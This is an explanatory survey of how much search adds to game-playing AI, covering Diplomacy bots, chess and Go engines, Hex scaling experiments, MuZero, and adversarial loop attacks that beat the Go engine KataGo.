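Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Each player writes orders for all of their armies and fleets, and everyone reveals them at the same time. Players nearly always need allies to win. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they must signal their intentions through their moves.

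Gray and colleagues carried out the cleanest ablation of these three games, because they tested one blueprint with and without search against the same opponents. They trained the blueprint network to imitate people, using 46,148 games from online play. Like AlphaGo Zero's network, it has a policy head and a value head. SearchBot is the same network with a search on top, which works in four steps:

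1. For each player, the policy head proposes a short list of likely actions, usually five for every unit that the player controls. An action is a complete set of orders, one per unit.
2. The program runs between 256 and 4,096 rounds of regret matching over these lists, for all seven players at once.
3. To find the reward for a combination of actions, it plays the game forward for two or three movement phases with everyone following the blueprint. The value head then estimates the final scores.
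4. SearchBot picks its own action at random from the probabilities of the final round.

SearchBot reconsiders only the current turn, so Gray and colleagues call this a search one move deep. The policy head contributes a great deal by narrowing the choice of actions. With an average of 26 valid orders per unit, a player with five units has about 12 million possible actions, and SearchBot considers 25 of them. Even when the researchers cut the list to two actions, SearchBot did far better than the blueprint. The search usually took between 2 and 20 minutes per turn, while the blueprint needed only one pass through the network.

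A player's score is the square of the number of supply centres it holds, divided by the sum of all players' squares. Seven equal players would average 14.3% each. The table shows the average score of one blueprint or one SearchBot against six copies of another program.

| Six opponents | Blueprint | SearchBot |
|---|---|---|
| DipNet, an earlier network that imitates people | 20.2% | 51.1% |
| DipNet after further training by reinforcement learning | 7.5% | 35.2% |
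| BRBot, a simpler searching program | 0.3% | 17.2% |

SearchBot scored 52.7% against six copies of its blueprint, while a single blueprint playing against six SearchBots scored 0.9%. These percentages don't convert into Elo points, but search clearly made a slightly above-average player dominant.

BRBot adds a different kind of search to the same blueprint. It considers only its own actions and assumes that the other six players will follow the blueprint. It scored 67.3% against DipNet, compared with SearchBot's 51.1%, but only 11.1% against six SearchBots, which is less than an equal one-seventh share. BRBot's search works well only when the other players behave as it assumes, so the measured benefit of search in Diplomacy depends on both the kind of search and the opponents.

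Gray and colleagues also invited the two top finishers from the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to look for weaknesses in the bots. In each game, one of them played against six copies of a bot, with 35 games per bot. Their average score was 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against the blueprint and 5.7% against SearchBot.

The researchers conclude that the largest gain came from search. But the better network reduced the experts' score by 16.6 percentage points and search reduced it by a further 16.8, so the two contributions were almost equal. Search looks more important in relative terms because it removed three-quarters of the remaining score. The experts faced SearchBot last, after the most practice, which makes their low score against it more convincing, although 35 games is a small sample.

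In anonymous games on a Diplomacy website, SearchBot averaged 26.6% over 116 games and ranked 17th of 901 players. Gray and colleagues report no comparable result for the blueprint, so these games don't show how much of SearchBot's strength came from search.

To give a network some of the benefit of search, researchers trained a copy on SearchBot's games so that it could choose an action in a single pass. They then trained opponents to exploit the copy. These opponents scored at least 42% against it and at least 54% against the original blueprint. Learning from a searching player made the network harder to exploit, although it remained weaker than SearchBot.

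### AlphaStar

Some programs have reached a high level without any tree search during play. The best known is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the real-time strategy game StarCraft II, which reached the Grandmaster league in 2019. Its network chooses actions directly, which corresponds to policy-only play. Gray and colleagues write that search has been part of almost every major breakthrough in game-playing AI, with real-time strategy games as the major exception.

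AlphaStar's network plays a complicated game with hidden information very well without search. It had no search to remove, so it provides no estimate of how much strength a player loses when search is taken away. Search might still have helped AlphaStar, since the Diplomacy blueprint was already a competent player before Gray and colleagues added search, which made it far stronger.

There are plausible reasons to leave search out of StarCraft II, though AlphaStar's success doesn't test them. The game doesn't wait for a player to think, so a search like SearchBot's, which needs minutes per turn, would be useless. There are also a huge number of possible actions, and the program can't see much of what its opponent is doing.

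### Why the gap might differ between games

Of the factors that affect the gap in strength between playing with and without search, the amount of search is the best tested, and the results for Braun's network and ELF OpenGo both show its effect. AlphaGo Zero searched thousands of positions before each move, while SPARTA and SearchBot reconsidered only one decision. Much of the variation between the published results may reflect these differences in the amount of search.

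Go also contains long forced sequences that are hard for a network to evaluate without search. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, and the outcome can depend on a single stone on the far side. Human beginners learn ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them late in training. Tian and colleagues tested their network on 100 ladder positions and found that raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations generally reduced its mistakes without eliminating them. It is unknown how much of the 2,130 points comes from ladders and similar sequences.

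Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks are poorly suited to ladders and memorise particular cases. If they are right, a transformer might narrow the gap in Go, as transformers did in chess.

How much search adds probably also depends on how strong the player is without it. The Hanabi experiments support this, because the more powerful search had a clearer advantage in the harder variant than in the ordinary game. But the variant changes the game itself as well as the room for improvement, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Hanabi's 25-point cap also hides differences between very good teams that an Elo rating would show.

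Draws would make the rating gap look smaller in chess than in Go, where the half-point in White's bonus prevents them. A chess engine that wins 20 games out of 100 and draws the other 80 leads by only 70 Elo points. If none of those 80 games could be drawn and the engine won three-quarters of them, it would lead by 241. No experiment has measured how much of the difference between the two games this effect explains.

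The length of a game could widen or narrow the gap between playing with and without search. Suppose a player without search has a 1% chance of making a losing blunder on each move. It would avoid one for 40 moves about 67% of the time, but for 120 moves only 30% of the time. Go games are usually longer than chess games, so a player without search has more chances to go wrong. But a longer game also gives the stronger side more time to recover. In some games against professionals, ELF OpenGo's estimate of its own chances fell suddenly after mistakes that included misread ladders, but it still won those games. A single mistake may matter less in Go than in chess, where losing one piece often decides the game. Nobody seems to have tested either effect by changing the length of a game or the damage an error does.

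The accuracy of the simulation is another possible cause. AlphaGo Zero searches with the exact rules of Go, so every position it considers could really occur. SPARTA and SearchBot also have to predict other players, so their results depend on how accurate those predictions are. Gray and colleagues note that SearchBot scored highest against its own blueprint, the opponent it could predict best, and that its score fell to 35.2% against the retrained DipNet. This drop is consistent with the explanation, but the retrained DipNet was also a stronger opponent than the blueprint, which could also have lowered the score. Exact rules aren't essential, since DeepMind's MuZero searches successfully with a learned model of the game.

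AlphaZero would allow a much cleaner comparison between games, because it learned chess, shogi and Go with almost the same method. A test could pit its policy alone against searches of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 simulations in each game. This would keep the engine and the search budget nearly constant, so differences in how much strength it loses without search would be easier to attribute to the games.

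## How the size of the drop depends on the yardstick

How much strength an engine loses without search can depend on its opponents. Leela's drop, for example, was smaller on Lichess than in the tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran. The order of the engines can also change. Leela with 400 simulations finished 147 points above a version of Stockfish that spends 50 milliseconds on each legal move in the tournament, but 93 points below it on Lichess.

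Chance may explain some of this 240-point swing, because the two engines played only 44 and 30 games on Lichess. Stockfish also ran on different hardware in the two settings. But the opponents were different too, and an Elo rating depends on them.

### Draws between strong engines

Draws make rating gaps look smaller in chess than in Go, and the effect is large between strong engines. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew 839. That score corresponds to a lead of 52 rating points. If only the 161 decisive games had counted, the lead would have been about 565 points.

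Draws probably have little effect on the gap between policy-only play and a long search, because the policy-only version loses nearly every game. They matter more when both versions search. In Braun's experiment with a small chess network, increasing the search from 100 to 1,000 simulations gained 469 points, while increasing it from 10,000 to 100,000 gained only 137. Part of that decline may come from a rising share of draws rather than from search finding fewer improvements.

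### One network, two Lichess ratings

Ruoss and colleagues trained their largest network, a transformer with 270 million parameters, to predict Stockfish's evaluations. On Lichess it reached a blitz rating of 2895 in 174 games against people, but only 2299 in 228 games that were almost all against other programs. This 596-point difference is larger than Leela's entire drop in the tournament when it played from its policy head alone.

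Ratings against people therefore can't be subtracted from ratings against programs. When both played in the same tournament, Leela with 400 simulations was 559 points stronger than the network without search. But the network's rating against people (2895) is 275 points higher than Leela's rating against programs (2620), so comparing those two ratings would wrongly suggest that the network is stronger.

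Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the two ratings:

- People usually resign when they are clearly losing, but programs play on, and the network sometimes fails to finish a won game.
- Most people on Lichess rarely play against programs, so the two groups' ratings may have drifted apart.
- The network makes occasional tactical mistakes, and programs may punish them more severely than people do.

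The network has trouble finishing won games because its training data gave every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, however many moves it took. The network also sorts its predictions into 128 equal ranges, and the top one covers everything above about 99.2%. It therefore gives a mate in three and a mate in five the same score. Since it has no record of its earlier moves, it can switch between winning plans without completing any of them, and each extra move is another chance to make a mistake.

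Some direct evidence supports the third explanation. Chess players of National Master level and above reviewed the network's games and found that when it lost to a program, the cause was usually a single tactical blunder. In one game, it captured a pawn with its bishop and lost the bishop to a simple pawn advance. The reviewers also described an aggressive style, with sacrifices that were difficult for people to answer even when unsound.

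Nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes. If the ratings have merely drifted apart, the network plays equally well against people and programs, and only its ratings differ. If tactical blunders are the main cause, search probably adds more strength against programs than against people, because search is good at catching such blunders.

A network's rating also depends on the starting position. Ruoss and colleagues tested their smallest network, with 9 million parameters, on Fischer random chess, in which the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order. Its rating against programs fell from 2054 to 1539. They didn't run the same test on an engine that uses search, so it is unclear how large the loss would have been with search.

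### The "grandmaster" dispute

The paper first appeared in February 2024 as "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search". Critics questioned the word "grandmaster". The grandmaster title normally requires an official rating of 2500, which players earn in slower games over the board, and Lichess ratings tend to be higher than official ones.

The network's 2895 is also a rating for blitz, where each player has only a few minutes for the whole game. Extra time helps people find better moves, but it doesn't help this network, which does the same calculation for each legal move however long it has. It needed an average of 57 milliseconds per move. In longer games, the same people would play better, so the network's rating against them would probably fall.

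Another objection was that the network had help from Stockfish, a program that uses search. When the network gave each of its five best moves more than a 99% chance of winning, the system checked this with Stockfish and then played whichever of the five Stockfish rated highest. This help applies only to games that the network has almost won, but it must have prevented some draws and losses, and Ruoss and colleagues don't give a rating without it.

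The first version also lacked a comparison with the best Leela networks, which could already play strongly without search. On 21 February 2024, Lc0 published its own comparison, which tested Leela's networks on 1,000 Lichess puzzles using a method close to DeepMind's.

The revised paper has a new title and includes Leela's T82 network with and without search. It acknowledges that Leela's networks reach higher ratings without search than DeepMind's transformers do, and it limits the grandmaster claim to games against people. It warns that opponents may find weaknesses in the network by playing it repeatedly, because the network nearly always chooses the same move in the same position.

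This answers the objection about Leela, though T82 was not the strongest Leela network by then. The revised paper reports no games at longer time limits. One of the researchers said in an online discussion that the network had beaten a grandmaster 6–0, also at blitz. The evidence supports grandmaster-level play in fast games against people, with some help from Stockfish at the end.

### Puzzle scores with and without search

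Puzzles give every engine the same positions, so the scores don't depend on the choice of opponents. Ruoss and colleagues used 10,000 puzzles from Lichess, with difficulty ratings from 399 to 2867. A puzzle counted as solved only if the engine found every move of the solution.

| | Policy-only | Value-only | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 56.1% | 82.0% | 95.6% |
| Leela (T82) | 88.6% | 95.9% | 99.6% |

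Which engine benefited more from search depends on how the results are counted. Compared with policy-only play, search raised AlphaZero's score by 39.5 percentage points and Leela's by 11, but it removed a larger share of Leela's failures (about 96%, compared with about 90% of AlphaZero's).

The choice between puzzles and games has an even larger effect on how valuable looking one move ahead seems. For both engines, value-only play, which searches one move deep, achieved about two-thirds of the puzzle-score improvement that came from 400 simulations. In the tournament, it achieved only 22% of the rating improvement for Leela and 31% for AlphaZero.

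Players with similar puzzle scores can also differ in playing strength. DeepMind's smallest transformer solved 88.9% of the puzzles, slightly more than policy-only Leela, but was 267 points weaker in the tournament. Puzzles mostly test whether a player can find a forced win, while games also contain many quiet positions, where Leela may have been much better.

### Longer mates

An overall puzzle score also depends on the mix of easy and hard puzzles. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* tested Leela's BT4 network without search on checkmate puzzles, grouped by the number of moves to mate. Each group had 20,000 positions, except mate in five, which had 5,000.

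| Moves to mate | Solved | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 97.0% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 89.0% | 11.0% |
| 4 | 77.6% | 22.4% |
| 5 | 70.7% | 29.3% |

The failure rate is about 73 times as high for mate in five as for mate in one. Little of the increase comes from longer puzzles having more moves to get wrong, because a player that found each move 99.6% of the time would still find five in a row 98% of the time. The moves themselves must be harder for the network when the mate is further away.

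The paper's overall score is 93.2%, but weighting the five groups by size gives 89.6%. The higher figure probably comes from a mix of puzzles with more short mates. The same network could score anywhere from 70.7% to 99.6%, depending on which of these puzzles a researcher chose.

Policy-only play can miss even a mate in one. In one position, BT4 gave a 35.8% probability to a pawn capture and only 28.8% to a queen move that was checkmate, so policy-only play would have missed the mate. A search would almost certainly have found it within a few simulations, because the queen move had a high prior and Leela scores checkmate exactly.

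### From single mistakes to lost games

Small differences in accuracy add up over a game, as the earlier example of a 1% blunder rate showed. Leela's puzzle scores give a rough idea of the effect. Suppose a game contains five positions, each as hard as an average puzzle from the DeepMind test, and a wrong move in any of them loses. At those scores, the policy-only version would get through all five 55% of the time, the value-only version 81%, and the version with 400 simulations 98%.

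The real numbers depend on how often such positions occur and whether the opponent notices the mistake. Against someone who misses half the mistakes, the weaker versions would lose much less often. The same error rate can therefore produce a large rating gap against programs and a smaller one against people.

### Errors against perfect play

Researchers can count mistakes in some endgames without relying on opponents or puzzle collections. Endgame tablebases record the result of perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings. *On the Road to Perfection?*, a University of Alberta thesis (Haque, 2021), used them to test Leela with and without search. Perfect play can also provide a fixed point for ratings, as in studies of the board game Hex.

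Haque counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. A slow win counted as correct. The test left out positions where every legal move led to the same result. It covered all the remaining positions in three endings with three pieces and six with four, more than 20 million in total. For five pieces, it used 830,716 positions from a single ending, queen and rook against queen.

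| Simulations | Three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy-only) | 0.0092% | 0.2306% | 1.8573% |
| 400 | 0 | 0.0034% | 0.0857% |
| 800 | 0 | 0.0012% | 0.0516% |
| 1,600 | 0 | 0.0004% | 0.0278% |

A search of 400 simulations removed all of the mistakes Leela's policy made with three pieces, 98.5% with four and 95.4% with five. By that measure, search helped less in the five-piece ending, but it prevented many more mistakes per thousand positions there because the policy made more to begin with. The endings differ in more than the number of pieces, since Haque chose the five-piece ending partly because it contains positions that are difficult for people.

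More simulations kept reducing the errors. In the four-piece endings, the total fell from 714 mistakes with 400 simulations to 249 with 800 and 89 with 1,600. Even 714 is a tiny fraction of the 20.6 million positions, so a match of a few hundred games would probably show no difference between 400 and 1,600 simulations in such simple endings, although the mistakes fell to an eighth.

Haque also tested a weak network from very early in training. Its policy chose a wrong move in 10% of the four-piece positions, and 1,600 simulations reduced this to 0.39%. The strong network did better than that without any search, at 0.23%.

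The mistakes that remained with 400 simulations were in positions where the win was many moves away, or where a wrong move would lose only after a long sequence. The policy's mistakes were instead most common at distances from mate that few positions share, even when the distance was short. The network may have trained on fewer positions at those distances, but Haque didn't check the training games. On mate puzzles, by contrast, longer mates were consistently harder for BT4.

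### When search replaces a correct move with a wrong one

Search sometimes made the choice worse. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, a shorter version of the thesis, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) traced several such cases to errors by the value head. Later in a search, the averaged values outweigh the priors, so if the value head misjudges most positions in one branch, extra simulations can strengthen the wrong conclusion.

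In one ending with a pawn on each side, advancing the pawn two squares wins and a king move only draws. The policy head gave the pawn move a slightly higher probability than the king move, 0.356 against 0.348. The value head scored the position after the king move higher, at 0.146 against 0.105, and the engine chose the king move with 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations. At about 2,200 simulations, the search reached positions further down the winning line that the value head scored above 0.99. From 2,700 simulations onwards, the engine played the winning move.

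A position with queen and rook against queen took much longer. The search preferred a winning move for the first 36 simulations, then preferred moves that only draw until it had run 80,187. In an experiment with 400 or even 10,000 simulations, search would appear to do harm in this position.

The value head can also correct the policy quickly. In another position, the policy head gave a drawing queen move a slightly higher probability than the winning move. The value head scored the position after the drawing move at 0.007 and the position after the winning move at 0.348, so the search switched to the winning move after only a few simulations.

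Corrections like this far outnumber the reversals. With the strong network, each increase in the search budget reduced mistakes in every ending that still had any. Haque and colleagues conclude that a deep enough search overcame the value head's errors in the endings they analysed. The queen-and-rook case suggests that this can take far more simulations than most experiments use.

### Leela and Stockfish in the same endgames

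*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared the two engines on endings with three to five pieces. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%.

The results behind these averages varied widely between endings. With three pieces, Stockfish was as good as or better than Leela. With four, Leela made mistakes in 0.88% of all positions and Stockfish in 1.48%. With five, the totals were almost equal, at 1.69% for Leela and 1.63% for Stockfish. Stockfish made fewer mistakes in five of the six five-piece endings, but it did so badly in the sixth, bishop and knight against pawn, that it lost nearly all of an otherwise clear advantage.

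"Without search" may also mean different things for the two engines. Stockfish's network evaluates positions but has no policy head to suggest a move, so Stockfish probably has to choose one by comparing the positions that follow, which is closer to value-only play.

Sadmine and colleagues then gave both engines 400 nodes in four groups of positions where their results had differed most clearly. Both made far fewer mistakes, and Leela still made fewer than Stockfish, but by a smaller margin. An equal number of nodes is a much tighter limit for Stockfish, which normally examines hundreds of times as many positions per second as an engine like Leela. With equal time, the result could easily have been different.

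The researchers also set both engines to a rating of 2850, the highest that Stockfish's strength setting allowed, so the comparison may not describe either at full strength. In queen against queen, Leela's policy made mistakes in 0.15% of positions in Haque's test and 0.96% in the later of the two Alberta studies. Most of that sixfold difference probably comes from the choice of network, though the studies also selected their positions slightly differently.

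## More or less search with the same network

Researchers can test one network at many search budgets to see how playing strength changes with more search, and whether more search eventually stops helping. Removing search entirely compares strength at only two points, with search and without it.

### Hex and the distance from perfect play

The fullest study of this kind uses Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks with a fast version of AlphaZero on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The smallest network had one layer with a single neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and, for each board size, played every pair of snapshots against each other 1,024 times.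 The engine searched 64 nodes per move, both in training and in these games.

Hex also has a fixed reference point for ratings that chess and Go lack, because a program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Jones set MoHex's rating to zero and measured every other player's distance from perfect play. The best networks scored about evenly with MoHex over 128 games. On the 9×9 board, random play is about 2,000 points below MoHex.

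The strength of the best snapshots at each level of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute, until it levelled off at perfect play. Reaching perfect play took about seven times as much compute for each step up in board size.

At 500 Elo points per tenfold increase, doubling the training compute adds about 150 points, for an expected score of 70%. Jones rounds this to two-thirds and compares it to a toy game. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute, and the player with the highest number wins. A player with r times as many draws as its opponent wins r of every r + 1 games, which the Elo formula converts into a lead of 400 × log₁₀(r). The toy game gives 400 points per tenfold increase, a little less than the 500 Jones measured in Hex. Jones says the resemblance may be a coincidence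 and needs testing in other games.

The 500-point figure also depends on how Jones calculated the ratings. When he rated each snapshot only by its games against one top player, the results were noisier and the slope was about 600.

### Trading training for search

Jones then took snapshots of networks trained on the 9×9 board and varied the search during play from 1 node to 512. Larger searches made the same snapshot much stronger, and better-trained networks needed less search to reach the same rating. For a given rating, each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the compute needed during play by a factor of about 15, until the search was down to a single node.

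For a fixed rating, this trade-off amounts to

T × S^0.85 = constant

where T is the training compute, S is the compute spent on each move, and 0.85 is log 10 / log 15. Halving the search therefore requires about 1.8 times as much training. To replace a search of 512 nodes with a single node, the compute at play has to fall by a factor of 512, which is 15 multiplied by itself about 2.3 times. The training compute then has to rise by a factor of 10^2.3, or about 200. Replacing a 64-node search would take about 34 times the training, and replacing an 8-node search about 6 times.

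These figures assume that the network stays the same size. If the extra training went into a network that needed four times as much compute per evaluation, one evaluation would use 1/128 of the compute of the original 512-node search instead of 1/512. On the same fitted line, matching that search would then take about 62 times the training compute.

Whether extra training is worthwhile depends on how many moves the engine will play. Jones found that a network needing only about 500,000 operations per evaluation could learn to play perfectly on the 9×9 board. A 512-node search with this network takes about 256 million operations. The largest training runs for that board used up to 10^17 operations, enough for about 390 million such searches. For a few thousand games, searching more would take far less computation than training more. Jones's explanation is that search only has to improve the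 choice in one position, whereas training has to improve play across all the positions the engine might meet.

### The S-shaped curves and their limits

When Jones plotted a snapshot's rating against the logarithm of its search budget, the curve was S-shaped. The rating rose slowly at first, then steeply, and then levelled off.

The gains probably start slowly because the first few simulations mostly explore the moves with the highest policy-head probabilities. A player that is already close to perfect has almost nothing left to gain from more search.

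The rating scale may also contribute to the levelling off, even though Hex has no draws. With perfect play, the first player always wins. Human players usually cancel this advantage by letting the second player swap sides, but Jones left that rule out and had each pair of players take turns going first. If a perfect player meets an opponent that makes a losing mistake in 10% of the games in which it moves first, the perfect player wins all the games in which it moves first itself and 10% of the others. Its total score is 55%, which is a lead of only 35 rating points.

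These numbers may not apply directly to chess or Go. Jones's networks were tiny, and he measured the trade-off on only one board size. His search was also modified to work with far fewer nodes than usual, so 64 nodes in his program may do as much as several hundred in Leela. A 9×9 Hex network can reach perfect play after about three hours of training on one graphics card, whereas nobody knows how far the best chess engines are from perfect play. Jones himself suggests that the smoothness of his results could be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules, though writers on language models often cite the trade-off.

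### Thinking time in chess and Go

In 2017, Silver and colleagues rated AlphaZero and Stockfish at a range of thinking times, relative to Stockfish at 40 milliseconds per move. AlphaZero gained more from extra time than Stockfish did, and in shogi it gained more than Elmo, that year's world-champion program. The results cast doubt on many programmers' belief that alpha-beta search was inherently better for these games.

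The comparison has some weaknesses. At the speeds that Silver and colleagues report, AlphaZero searches about 3,200 positions in 40 milliseconds and Stockfish searches 2.8 million. Stockfish was therefore searching far more positions even at the shortest thinking time, so each doubling of that time may already have added less to its strength. In their match, Stockfish also had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had analysed, which would fill up within seconds at its speed. If this comparison used the same setting, it would have hurt Stockfish most at long thinking times.

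Dividing each rating gain by the number of times the search doubled makes experiments with different search budgets comparable. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimated the strength of the Go engine KataGo at several budgets. The table shows these estimates alongside the chess results for Braun's small network and Leela's T82, counting policy-only play as one simulation.

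| Engine | Simulations per move | Rating gain | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo (Go) | 1 to 8 | 325 | 108 |
| KataGo (Go) | 8 to 512 | 1,437 | 240 |
| Braun's network (chess) | 1 to 100 | 798 | 120 |
| Braun's network (chess) | 100 to 1,000 | 469 | 141 |
| Braun's network (chess) | 1,000 to 10,000 | 189 | 57 |
| Braun's network (chess) | 10,000 to 100,000 | 137 | 41 |
| Leela T82 (chess) | 1 to 400 | 566 | 65 |

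KataGo and Braun's network gained less from early doublings than from later ones, as in the lower part of Jones's curves. The difference was large for KataGo and small for Braun's network.

Leela's T82 gained much less per doubling than Braun's network did over a similar range, as expected for a stronger network. There is little evidence on how much Leela gains beyond 400 nodes. Informal estimates rate a 2021 version at about 3000 on a human scale with 100 nodes and 3300 with 1,000, or about 90 points per doubling. Those estimates are too rough to show whether the gain per doubling rises or falls as nodes increase.

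### Diminishing returns and draws

In chess, the gain from each doubling of search clearly shrinks, at least for Braun's network. In Go, this is less clear. Wang and colleagues plotted KataGo's ratings against the logarithm of its search budget and got nearly straight lines for both weak and strong networks. However, ELF OpenGo gained little from extra search at the largest budgets when playing Black.

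Draws could explain much of the difference between the two games. Suppose that a chess engine with twice its opponent's search always wins three games for every one it loses. If 23% of games are draws, it scores 69% and leads by about 141 points, the gain that Braun measured for each doubling between 100 and 1,000 simulations. If 77% are draws, it scores 56% and leads by only 41 points, the gain per doubling between 10,000 and 100,000. A rise in draws could therefore account for the whole decline in the gain per doubling, even if the ratio of wins to losses stayed the same.

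This calculation shows only that draws could be enough. To find out whether they are, an experimenter would have to report wins, draws and losses at each budget, or start games from unbalanced openings that rarely end in draws. Counting mistakes, as Haque did in chess endings, avoids the problem.

Wang and colleagues based the straight lines in Go on games between KataGo networks, a method that can inflate ratings, so the lines don't prove constant returns either.

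### MuZero in Go and Atari games

AlphaZero searches with the exact rules of the game, while MuZero learns a substitute for them. One part of its network turns the current position into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A second part takes a hidden state and a possible move and produces the next hidden state, and a third gives move probabilities and a value for each state. During the search, nothing outside the network checks whether a move is legal or the game has ended.

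Small errors in a learned model might build up as the search goes deeper. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues tested this in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) by giving trained versions of MuZero and AlphaZero different amounts of time per move in Go. Both had trained with 800 simulations per move, which took about 0.1 seconds. MuZero kept up with AlphaZero up to 10 seconds per move, about 100 times as long as its training searches, even though it had been trained to predict only five moves ahead.

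The same test on 57 Atari video games gave a very different result. MuZero had trained on these games with 50 simulations per move. It already played well with a single simulation, which amounts to playing the policy head's choice. With more search, its average score rose slightly, levelled off at around 100 simulations, and then fell slightly.

Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest two reasons why search helps less in Atari than in Go. The learned model may be less accurate in Atari games, so a deep search would rely on worse predictions. The policy may also have learned most of what search can add by the end of training. In the game Ms. Pacman, they found that search improved on the raw policy throughout training, but by much less than in Go. Atari games also offer at most 18 actions at a time, compared with hundreds in Go, so a policy has fewer wrong actions to choose from.

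The scoring method may hide some of the benefit of more search. In Pong and Boxing, MuZero reached the maximum possible scores of 21 and 100 with its usual 50 simulations, so more search could not improve them. Each game's score is converted to a percentage of the gap between random play and a human tester, then averaged across all the games. Three games (Time Pilot, Assault and Krull) supply more than a quarter of the total, so a change in those three could outweigh improvements in many others. In Go, the opponent also tries to exploit any mistake, so better moves keep helping in a way that they may not against a fixed video game.

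### An opponent that KataGo's search can't stop

Rating gains show that search helps against ordinary opponents, but not whether it corrects a particular weakness in the network. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained adversaries, programs meant only to beat KataGo. An adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its weights. It learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and when it searched, it used KataGo's policy head to predict the replies.

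The first adversary found a trick that worked against the policy head alone. Two passes in a row end a game of Go, and KataGo passed while it still needed to capture some hopeless enemy stones. Human players would usually agree that such stones were dead, but computer Go rules count them as alive, so KataGo lost. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, after training with only 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

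The adversary's win rate dropped to about 15% when KataGo ran just eight simulations per move, and the attack stopped working at 32. Search easily corrects this kind of mistake because one more pass ends the game, and the rules then determine the exact result.

Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a second adversary. This adversary gets KataGo to build a group of stones in a closed loop and then captures the whole loop. Training it took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

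| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy-only) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already stronger than any human player at 128 simulations. Ten million simulations can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. With only 50 games at each of the two largest budgets, the difference between 82% and 72% could be due to chance, but the fall from 97.3% is too large for that.

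The adversary loses to amateur Go players, so it wins only by exploiting this weakness. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and its estimate often fell sharply only one move before KataGo lost the loop. Search can't easily correct this mistake because the value head misjudges the whole branch, much as Leela's did in the queen-and-rook ending.

Giving the adversary more search didn't help either. It did best with 128 to 600 simulations, possibly because its strategy relies on KataGo's blind spot rather than on calculating further ahead. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from the game records and used it without computer help to beat KataGo and another engine, Leela Zero, when each ran 100,000 simulations per move.

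### Retraining KataGo against the attack

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its self-play games from positions with these loops. The original adversary soon stopped winning, even against KataGo with only 32 simulations. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of its games against the improved network at 4,096 simulations.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later KataGo networks and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* In one, they alternated nine times between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training an adversary against the improved KataGo. In the other, they trained a new Go engine with a transformer instead of a convolutional network. New adversaries beat every version, mostly with new forms of the loop attack. The transformer lost 78% of its games even with 65,536 simulations per move, so convolutional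 networks aren't the cause of the weakness.

Tseng and colleagues also propose a way to measure how well search repairs a weakness. They compare how quickly more search improves the engine's results against an adversary with how quickly it improves them against a fixed copy of the engine. The table applies the same idea to the published win rates. Its last column shows each change in win rate as Elo points per doubling of search.

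| KataGo version and attack | Win rate with less search | Win rate with more search | KataGo's gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, original loop attack | 97.3% at 4,096 | 72% at 10 million | 41 |
| May 2023, loop attack | 47% at 4,096 | 17.5% at 100,000 | 54 |
| December 2023, loop attack | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | 70 |
| May 2024, loop attack | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 37 |
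| After nine rounds, final loop attack | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | 30 |
| After nine rounds, separately trained attack | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | 268 |

Against ordinary opponents, KataGo gains about 240 points per doubling between 8 and 512 simulations. Wang and colleagues estimated that an older KataGo network gained 834 points between 1,600 and 80,000 simulations, or about 150 per doubling. In the first five rows of the table, KataGo gained less than half that much per doubling. These figures are rough because some of the win rates come from only 40 or 50 games, but the pattern holds for networks trained very differently.

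The last row shows that search can still defend well against some attacks. That adversary also used a loop, but it succeeded only against short searches. Tseng and colleagues found another attack of this kind, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then couldn't legally recapture. The attack won 91% of games when KataGo had 512 simulations but was much less effective when KataGo searched more.

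### Testing whether Leela's evaluations are consistent

Researchers have also looked for errors in Leela by comparing evaluations that should agree. A position should have the same value for the player to move if the colours are swapped and the board is turned round, and its value should stay about the same after the engine plays its recommended move. In tests with up to 1,600 nodes, Leela sometimes gave very different values to such pairs, including positions from games between master-level players.

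A chess player objected that these budgets were too small to represent a superhuman engine. In one of the mirrored pairs, the player's copy of Leela found the winning rook move in both positions after about 12,000 nodes, which took a few seconds. In a tournament, Leela would search far more nodes, so the published failures might never affect one of its games.

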